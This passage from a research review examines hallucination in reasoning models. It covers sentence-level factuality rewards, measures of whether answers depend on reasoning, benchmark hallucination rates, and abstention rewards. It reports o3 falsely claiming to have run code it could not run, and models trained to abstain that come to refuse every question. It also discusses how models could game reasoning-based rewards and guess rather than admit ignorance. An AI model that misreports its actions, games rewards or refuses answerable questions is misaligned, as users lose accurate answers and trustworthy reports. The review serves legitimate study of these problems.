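GRPO turns these totals into an advantage for each rollout, and FSPO then adjusts that advantage for each sentence. If the rollout's advantage is positive, FSPO reverses the sign for contradicted sentences. If the advantage is negative, FSPO reverses the sign for entailed sentences. Neutral sentences keep the rollout's advantage.

In the Ledger example, suppose the evidence covers every statement. The first rollout has one contradicted sentence and two entailed ones, so its total is 1 + 1/3, or 1.33. The second has the same mixture but a wrong answer, so its total is 0.33. The rollout advantages are again +1 and −1, but the sentence advantages differ:

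| Sentence | GRPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| "Ledger was born in Melbourne." | +1 | −1 |
| "Melbourne is in Australia." | +1 | +1 |
| "Australia's capital is Canberra." | +1 | +1 |
| "Ledger was born in Perth." | −1 | +1 |
| "Perth is in Australia." | −1 | +1 |
| "Australia's capital is Sydney." | −1 | −1 |

FSPO also gives a model some reason to abstain, although Li and Ng did not design it for that. If the second rollout had ended with "I don't know the capital", its total would be 0.67 instead of 0.33, because that sentence is neutral. A correct last sentence and answer would bring the total to 2, so guessing has the higher expected total only if the chance of being right is above 20%. This threshold falls as the chain gets longer, because each sentence counts for less in the average. In a chain of 30 sentences whose first 29 are entailed, it is about 3%.

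Li and Ng trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia passages. The mathematics problems came without evidence, so the models received the ordinary reward on them. The table compares the percentages for each model before and after training.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
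| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Some of these gains come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the sentence scores. To separate the two, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with ordinary GRPO, and again with the combined reward but without the sign reversals. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval and MATH-500. It also improved results when they used Reinforce++ instead of GRPO. HaluEval accuracy stopped improving beyond 2,000 factual questions in the training data, and MATH-500 accuracy fell with 8,000.

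FSPO's chains of thought were about as long as GRPO's but had higher factuality scores. This is expected, because FSPO trains the model to raise those scores.

In a later replication, *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller benefits. They trained three other models with GRPO and FSPO, using the same data and settings. The table gives the models' average scores on HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The last column shows results for their own method, SSC-GRPO.

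| Model | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.4 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 38.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

FSPO's advantage over GRPO was between −0.3 and +1.2 points. On TruthfulQA alone, it left Qwen3-4B-Instruct 5.4 points behind GRPO.

These results are also relevant to Li and Ng's main claim, because they cover the same models before and after ordinary GRPO. All three models improved on all three benchmarks, so outcome-based training does not necessarily increase hallucination as these benchmarks measure it. However, the training data included 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so a model could have scored higher while becoming less willing to say "I don't know".

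### What the verifier needs

FSPO needs evidence about each question. HotpotQA supplies the relevant Wikipedia passages, but most training questions come with no such evidence. The passages may also omit the fact in dispute. If they don't mention Ledger's birthplace, "Ledger was born in Melbourne" counts as neutral and keeps its advantage of +1, just as it would under GRPO.

The verifier also has to be accurate, because a wrong label can train the model in the wrong direction on a whole sentence. Li and Ng used HHEM-2.1, a model for detecting unsupported statements, but give no figures for its accuracy on chains of thought. Reasoning is harder to check than ordinary prose because a sentence may state a possibility that the model later rejects. A verifier that reads sentences separately could mark that possibility as contradicted, and training would then make the model less likely to consider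 alternatives. This could be harmful, since Yoon and colleagues found that removing passages that consider alternatives from a chain of thought made stated confidence less accurate.

Outside checks can also reduce hallucination in longer answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automated factuality checks lowered hallucination rates by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks of long-form answers. The answers also became 23% more detailed, so the model did not reduce its errors merely by writing less.

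### Errors on facts the model knows

A model that already knows the facts it gets wrong may not need a verifier with outside evidence. To test how often this happens, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 mathematics problems and had a larger model check each final answer. If the answer was wrong, the larger model looked for the first sentence that led the reasoning astray and classified it as either a factual error or a contradiction of something earlier in the problem or solution. For factual errors, it turned the point into a separate question and asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct without showing it the rest of the reasoning.

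Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 66.3% of the problems. In another 22.8%, it made a factual error in its reasoning but answered a separate question about the same point correctly. It got the separate question wrong in 3.8%, and the remaining 7.1% were contradictions. So in about two-thirds of its wrong solutions, the model made a mistake that it avoided when asked about the point alone. With a different judge model, the share was 59%.

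The "facts" in this experiment are mathematical steps, such as a sum or a derivative. In one case, a model listed the proper divisors of 220 correctly but added them up to 304 instead of 284. Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning interferes with knowledge the model has, but a random slip could produce the same error. If a model gets a sum right 95% of the time, it will probably get it right on a second attempt, with or without the surrounding text. Repeating the step several times in its original context would help distinguish between the two explanations.

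A second experiment gives some support to interference. The researchers used a language model to add irrelevant conditions to problems that were meant to leave the answers unchanged. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.7% to 75.1%, and a version trained for long reasoning fell from 94.8% to 81.5%. Some of the drop may come from faulty edits that changed the answer.

Their training method, SSC-GRPO, checks each step against the other rollouts in the group instead of outside evidence. The model in training judges whether each other rollout supports or contradicts the step, and rollouts with correct answers count four times as much as the rest. In a correct rollout, a step with a consistency score one standard deviation below that rollout's average gets 5% less credit. The adjustment cannot exceed 20%, so training still makes a false step before a right answer more likely, though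 by slightly less. Hu and colleagues found that training collapsed when they removed the scaling and the limit, so making the correction much stronger may be difficult.

After this training, the share of problems with a factual error on a known point fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. Hu and colleagues do not give the corresponding figure for ordinary GRPO, which may also have reduced the share. Training took about 40% longer than with GRPO. The method can't correct an invented fact that appears in most rollouts, because their agreement would make it look reliable. It is therefore better suited to correcting occasional arithmetic slips than a wrong birthplace that the model gives consistently.

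### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A false step can affect the answer only if the model uses it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures of how a chain of thought relates to the answer.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the chain. The researchers cut the chain off after each token in turn and measured the probability that the model would then give its original answer. If p_k is this probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

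CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model already gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before any reasoning, and still does at the end, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last few tokens, CIR is high.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the chain. The researchers removed the answer from the text, then asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, for an answer twice, once with both the question and the chain and once with only the chain. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

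Yu and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome-based reward on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

On puzzles where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason. The model trained to reason had a final accuracy about 18 points higher on puzzles where either measure was high.

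The team found two ways to raise both CIR and SR. One was to fine-tune the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. On eight puzzles with very low scores, 64 examples raised final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy also improved. The other was to add either measure to the reward, which generally raised both and left accuracy about the same.

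A model could exploit these rewards, raising SR by copying the question into its reasoning or CIR by becoming worse at answering without the chain. When the researchers removed any restatement of the question, the SR gains remained. The chains from models trained with these rewards also contained more specific intermediate steps, which suggests that the gains were at least partly real.

Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is true. The rollout that gave Ledger's birthplace as Melbourne would probably have an SR of 1, since anyone who reads it would answer Canberra. Rewarding CIR and SR can therefore make false steps easier to find, but correcting them requires something like FSPO's verifier.

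### Whether false steps predict false answers

Li and Ng, like Hu and colleagues, looked for false steps only in solutions with wrong answers. Their results suggest that a wrong answer often follows a mistake in the reasoning, but not how often such a mistake leads to a wrong answer, because they didn't check correct solutions, which may also contain false steps. If 80% of wrong solutions and 80% of correct ones contained a false step, a user who found one would learn nothing about whether the answer was correct. *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines "reasoning hallucination" as coherent but factually incorrect reasoning that leads to a faulty conclusion, which excludes false steps that precede a correct answer.

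The strength of the connection probably depends on the task. A wrong sum in a long calculation usually makes the result wrong. Ledger's false birthplace doesn't affect the answer as long as it is in Australia, and on a puzzle with CIR near zero, a false statement in the chain is unlikely to change the answer. A false step is therefore a useful sign that the answer may be wrong when the model needs its reasoning to reach that answer. It is less safe to infer from a correct answer that the steps are true.

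## Hallucination rates of released reasoning models

Public concern about hallucination in reasoning models began largely with figures OpenAI published about its own products. In April 2025 it released o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a model before release. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares the two models with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people. The hallucination rate on PersonQA was 0.16 for o1, 0.33 for o3 and 0.48 for o4-mini.

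### o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA

OpenAI also gives each model's accuracy, which was 0.47 for o1, 0.59 for o3 and 0.36 for o4-mini. Accuracy and hallucination rate both appear to be shares of all questions, since they never add up to more than 1 on either test. If so, the remainder is the share of questions the model did not answer. The last three rows of the table are calculated on that assumption.

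| Out of 100 PersonQA questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Not answered | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

o3 attempted 29 more questions than o1, and ended up with 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. A benchmark that counts only correct answers records this as an improvement of 12 points. It is also what the incentive to guess would produce, although some of the 12 may be facts that o3 knew and o1 did not.

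OpenAI explained the result by noting that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", some accurate and some hallucinated. It attributed o4-mini's rate to size, because smaller models know less about the world, and said that more research was needed to understand the results. A model that abstains less makes more claims by definition, so the remark about claims does not explain why o3 abstained on 8% of questions when o1 had abstained on 37%.

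The change was smaller on SimpleQA. o1 got 47% of questions right and 44% wrong, and o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong. o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, so o3 could not attempt many more.

OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so the comparison shows at most that something changed between two generations of reasoning models. It can't show what reinforcement learning does to a model that has had none.

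### Claims about actions that o3 never took

In the same month, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published tests in which a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have taken actions it could not take, such as running Python code. In one conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. OpenAI's o-series models made false claims about running code more often than its GPT models, which did not use long reasoning.

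Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at Transluce, suggested that the kind of reinforcement learning used for the o-series may amplify problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces but does not remove. His suggestion is consistent with outcome-based reward, which never penalises a model for inventing an account of how it reached its answer.

Transluce could not test the hypothesis because it had access only to finished models. It also proposed a cause unrelated to the reward, which is that OpenAI's models do not keep their earlier chains of thought as a conversation continues. If a user asks o3 how it got an answer, o3 no longer has the reasoning and may produce a plausible account instead. A model that used a code tool during training may also describe using it when the tool is missing. Both explanations predict false claims about actions, but neither predicts more wrong answers on PersonQA,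 so the two findings may have different causes.

### A reasoning model that abstains

OpenAI later published a comparison in which a newer reasoning model gave fewer wrong answers than an older one. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was almost as accurate as o4-mini (22% against 24%), but it abstained on 52% of questions instead of 1%, so it answered 26% incorrectly instead of 75%.

The small loss of accuracy suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. It attempted 51 fewer questions in every 100 than o4-mini but gave only two fewer correct answers. Roughly a quarter of o4-mini's attempts succeeded, so skipping 51 of them at random would have lost it about 12 correct answers. Random abstention could explain the smaller loss only if gpt-5-thinking-mini could have answered many more of the questions correctly than o4-mini.

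This is good evidence that a model can reason at length and still decline to guess, but it does not show which change reduced the guessing. OpenAI may have altered the reward, added examples of abstention during fine-tuning, given more weight to human preferences, or started from a different base model. Any of these could reduce guessing, and several would leave the reward for reasoning problems unchanged.

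The reported figures for o4-mini vary. The system card gives it 20% correct and 79% wrong on SimpleQA, both four percentage points worse than in the later comparison. Sampling error on more than 4,000 questions is too small to explain this gap, so the model, the settings or the questions must have differed between the two tests. OpenAI warns that it takes comparison values from the latest versions of live models, which may vary from those at launch. The gap is much smaller than the difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but twice as large as the gain in accuracy from o1 to o3.

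### How AA-Omniscience scores models

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so outside tests are more useful for comparing companies. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs one of the largest, *AA-Omniscience*. It consists of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). According to the firm's *AA-Omniscience* page, an agent built on a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

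The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstentions count as zero, so a guess raises the expected score only if its probability of being right is above 0.5. Based on the SimpleQA results above, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini would score −51.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is

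wrong / (wrong + partial answers + not attempted)

OpenAI calculates hallucination rates on PersonQA as shares of all questions, which gives 33% for o3. Under Artificial Analysis' definition, o3's rate would be about 80%, slightly higher than o4-mini's.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions and no tool use for the new version, so models must answer from memory. Most models score lower on it, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in questions. The hallucination rate should change much less than the score, because questions that a model answers correctly count in neither the rate's numerator nor its denominator.

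Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, only the scores on those questions would have risen. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so there is little sign of such training.

### From late 2025 to late 2026

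When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. It attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%.

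Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon afterwards with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy, but had a hallucination rate of 88%. When Gemini 3 Pro could not answer correctly, it nearly always gave a false answer instead of declining.

Google's own results from the same period look much more favourable. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a 35% lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Parametric, its test of facts held in a model's memory, and a 55% lower one on FACTS Search. The two sets of results are compatible because Gemini 3 Pro had learned more facts, and so made fewer errors overall, but still guessed when it lacked a fact.

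By early November 2026, the highest score on AA-Omniscience had risen from 13 to 54, on a harder set of questions. The table compares two of the three top-scoring models. The shares of correct, wrong and other responses for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the last three figures for Claude Fable 5.1, are calculated from Artificial Analysis's published figures. They may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

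| Model and setting | Score | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test but gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. The companies' positions were reversed in 2025, when Anthropic's models did well by declining to answer more often and Google's by answering more questions correctly. A low hallucination rate is therefore not a fixed trait of one company's models, and long reasoning alone does not explain a high rate.

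The lowest rate on the same list was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is not among the top three on the main score, so it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. It leaves about half or more without a complete answer. Whether that is better than Claude Fable 5.1's behaviour depends on how much a false answer would harm the user. In the benchmark's score, one wrong answer cancels one correct answer, which is too lenient for a question about a drug dose and may be too strict for a pub quiz.

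In the news article *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) wrote that Carbon, which Google had not released, "hallucinates" 4.2% of the time, and cited a 7 November update to the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' list from the start of that month gives Carbon 11%. Voss may have attributed Argon's rate to Carbon, since 4.2% rounds to Argon's 4%, or the update may have changed the results. Until another source confirms 4.2%, 11% is the safer figure. "Of the time" is also misleading, because the rate excludes questions the model answered correctly.

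A model that knows little can also have a very low hallucination rate. On the earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model without long reasoning, had the lowest rate as of September 2026, at 1%. This means it gave wrong answers to 1% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model could achieve that by refusing nearly every question, so the hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

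### Conversations and web search

Much of what people ask reasoning models to do is unlike answering short questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models on 950 multi-turn conversations about legal, medical, research and coding questions, where a false statement in one answer can become the basis for the next. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference fails a check (for example, because the cited source does not exist) or if the source does not support the claim's content.

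Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of its time, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. A model that can look up a source can still misreport what the source contains. Hallucination rates also depended on a model's general ability, its reasoning effort, the type of question and the position in the conversation.

These rates are much higher than those on tasks where the prompt supplies the facts. Voss cites a July 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which GPT-5.4 hallucinated in 7% of simple summaries and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.3%. Both results are consistent with HalluHard, because a summary does not require the model to recall anything.

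In open-ended answers, the chance of an error also depends on how much the model writes. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. A model that gives longer answers can therefore mislead more users even if each claim is as likely to be true as before. This makes OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims ambiguous. On PersonQA it means that o3 attempts more questions, but in a long answer it could mean that o3 adds more detail. Only attempting more questions clearly involves guessing instead of abstaining.

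### Other explanations for the differences

Model size is the explanation that OpenAI gave for o4-mini. To see how far it goes, the share of wrong answers can be split into two factors, which are the share of questions that a model does not answer correctly and the share of those on which it gives a false answer. On PersonQA:

- o1: 0.53 × 0.30 = 0.16
- o3: 0.41 × 0.80 = 0.33
- o4-mini: 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48

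The difference in hallucination rate between o3 and o4-mini comes entirely from how much they knew. o4-mini knew less, as OpenAI expected of a smaller model, and was about as likely as o3 to guess when it did not know. o3 made twice as many errors as o1 even though it answered more questions correctly, so that difference comes entirely from o3's greater tendency to guess when it did not know.

Size does not determine the second factor. Press coverage in 2025 reported a PersonQA hallucination rate of 14.8% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model released shortly before o3. That was lower than o1's rate. OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. In its example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how likely its answer is to be right. The results of gpt-5-thinking-mini and MiniCPM5-1B are consistent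 with this.

Distillation is harder to rule out. In the open models that Zeng and colleagues tested, most of the drop in abstention came with distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and later reinforcement learning changed it little. If OpenAI trained o4-mini partly on a larger model's responses, o4-mini may have learned to answer everything from those responses. Reinforcement learning of the larger model could still be the underlying cause. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used distillation for o4-mini or gpt-5-thinking-mini. If it did use distillation for gpt-5-thinking-mini, that model would have learned from a more cautious one.

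Missing tools could affect o3 in particular. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools such as web browsing and Python during its chain of thought, but does not specify whether it could search the web on PersonQA. During training, attempting a question about an obscure person may have been sensible because o3 could look the person up. Without search, the same willingness to attempt such questions would produce false answers. A test without tools still fairly measures what a model does from memory, but it may exaggerate the difference between a model trained to search and one that was not. The results on HalluHard suggest that search would lower the hallucination rate without bringing it close to zero.

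A change of test questions might explain a few points, as it may have for o4-mini on SimpleQA, but it could hardly explain the largest gaps, such as the fall from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The reasoning setting is a more serious problem, because Artificial Analysis lists its results by setting, such as High or Max, and companies use these labels for different amounts of reasoning.

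The causes of these hallucination rates are hard to identify, mainly because developers do not publish their training recipes. OpenAI describes the training of the o-series as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. It does not disclose what reward an abstention received, how many training questions had no answer, or how much preference training followed. Stronger pressure from a right-or-wrong reward would produce a rise like the one from o1 to o3, but a change in pretraining data or less preference training could too. The low rates of some models in 2026 are just as hard to explain. Google may have changed the reward for Gemini 4, or it may have kept a right-or-wrong reward for mathematics and code and taught the model to abstain at another stage.

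## Rewards that let the model abstain

A right-or-wrong reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a false answer. The most direct fix is a ternary reward, which scores correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers separately. Training with such rewards usually reduces errors, but it often reduces correct answers too, and some models have ended up refusing every question.

### How the penalty sets a threshold

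Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns a and a wrong answer earns −L. If the model would be right with probability p, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is more than a whenever

p > (a + L) / (1 + L)

With a right-or-wrong reward, a and L are both zero, so the threshold is zero. If abstaining earns 0 and wrong answers cost L, the threshold is L/(1 + L). A developer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above t should therefore set

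L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3, and 0.9 needs 9. The penalty grows very quickly as the threshold approaches 1, reaching 99 at a threshold of 0.99.

Rewarding abstention also raises the threshold. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer −1, the threshold is 0.75, the same as when a wrong answer scores −3 and an abstention 0. These two rewards are equivalent in GRPO, because subtracting 0.5 from 1, 0.5 and −1 and then doubling the results gives 1, 0 and −3.

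### The advantages under a ternary reward

The table shows the same three groups of eight rollouts as before, now with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The last column gives the advantage of an abstention under the right-or-wrong reward.

| Group of eight | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout | Each abstention | Each abstention, right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstaining | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −0.38 |
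| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | none in group | −0.58 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 7 correct, 1 abstaining | +0.38 | none in group | −2.65 | −2.65 |

In the first group, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. GRPO now reinforces the two abstentions. The advantages of the six attempts add up to about −1.41, so training discourages answering in general. This is appropriate when only one attempt in six succeeds.

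The second group matters most for hallucination. Under the right-or-wrong reward, the model learned nothing from questions it always got wrong, but now it learns to abstain on them. The third group has not changed, so GRPO still discourages refusing questions that the model can usually answer.

However, the size of the penalty has no effect when a group contains only two kinds of outcome. Each abstention in the second group gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, 1 or 0.01. The size matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes. In the first group, for example, a penalty of 9 would raise each abstention's advantage from +0.71 to +1.21.

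### One fixed penalty

Wei and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in their method, TruthRL. They trained two instruction-following models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives percentages of CRAG questions, with abstentions calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and setting | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
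|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | No training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| | Right-or-wrong | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | Ternary | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | No training | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| | Right-or-wrong | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | No training | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
| | Right-or-wrong | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
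| | Ternary | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

With documents, the ternary reward halved Llama's wrong answers compared with the right-or-wrong reward and lowered its accuracy by fewer than 4 points. Without documents, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 56 points and its accuracy by about 10. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the right-or-wrong model gave false answers to nearly all of them.

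The team also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. As the reward increased from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, abstention rose as expected, from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 because it had the best score, but they calculated the score as correct answers minus wrong ones, which also counts abstentions as 0. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, by 51.6 to 49.2.

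### Choosing the penalty

No single penalty suits every use, so in *Honesty over Accuracy* Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

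They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and solved only about 63%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore lost about seven correct answers for each error it prevented. That is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not for homework help.

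Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty at 1 and varied the abstention reward in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained two models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
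|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the models differed by much more than that. At the highest setting, Qwen still answered most questions and made far fewer errors, while Granite stopped answering altogether.

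*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found a sudden jump in abstention when it trained TruthRL models with five abstention rewards between −1 and 0. At −1, the same reward as for an error, the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9 they answered far fewer, and raising the reward further did not steadily reduce the number they answered.

A reward of −0.9 for abstaining corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 0.05, so a model that maximised expected reward would still answer almost everything. GRPO's normalisation may explain the result, since in a group containing only errors and abstentions, a reward of −0.9 for abstaining gives the same advantages as a reward of 0. Wei et al. and Jha et al. saw more gradual changes with GRPO, possibly because more of their groups contained correct answers as well as errors and abstentions.

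Che and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which the model has almost stopped answering. If a group has one attempt and seven abstentions, the attempt gets +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the nominal penalty. These values cancel out on average when the model is right half the time, so the effective penalty is 1 and the effective threshold is 0.5. The model would therefore answer too readily for a developer who wanted a threshold of 0.9 and abstain too often for one who wanted 0.05.

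### One model that follows a stated target

Training a new model for every penalty takes a lot of compute. A single model could serve many uses if the user could state a confidence target in the prompt, such as 0.75, and the model answered only when its chance of being right exceeded that target. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, tried this by varying the target t during training and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t), but its model behaved almost identically at every target. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on several stated penalties, and it responded only weakly to them.

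*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the first failure to the same normalisation. Most rollout groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the advantages carried almost no information about the target. The paper's method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Without the division, a penalty of 9 produces much larger updates than a penalty of 1, so high targets dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. For a target of 0.9, the rewards start at 1, 0 and −9 and end at 0.1, 0 and −0.9. The threshold stays at 0.9 throughout, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which choice is best. In a test with b fixed at 0, abstention rates fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed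 at 1 the model did not learn to distinguish the targets.

He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematical and factual questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

The shortfall was mostly in factual recall. On MATH-500, accuracy on attempted questions met every target. On a version of SimpleQA, it fell short by 38 points on average, compared with 39 for a model trained with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The RLEC model could answer fewer than 5% of these questions correctly, so it should have refused nearly all of them at most targets. He and colleagues also scored each response by its RLEC reward with b at 1, averaged over the targets. The model got −0.107 on SimpleQA, better than the −0.213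 from ordinary training but worse than the 0 it would have earned by always abstaining.

### Collapse into refusing everything

The main risk of these rewards is that the model abstains too often, and in the worst case it never answers. This happened with Granite on medical questions and with the puzzle model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20. Gao and colleagues trained a model on Natural Questions (NQ) with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and with 64 questions per batch it soon abstained on every question.

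According to Che and colleagues, this can happen only if the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold, so that answering every question would earn less reward on average than abstaining. The medical results fit this condition. When "I don't know" was not an option, the untrained Granite model answered 46.8% of questions correctly, which is below the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65 at which it largely or completely stopped answering. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, above both thresholds, and kept answering.

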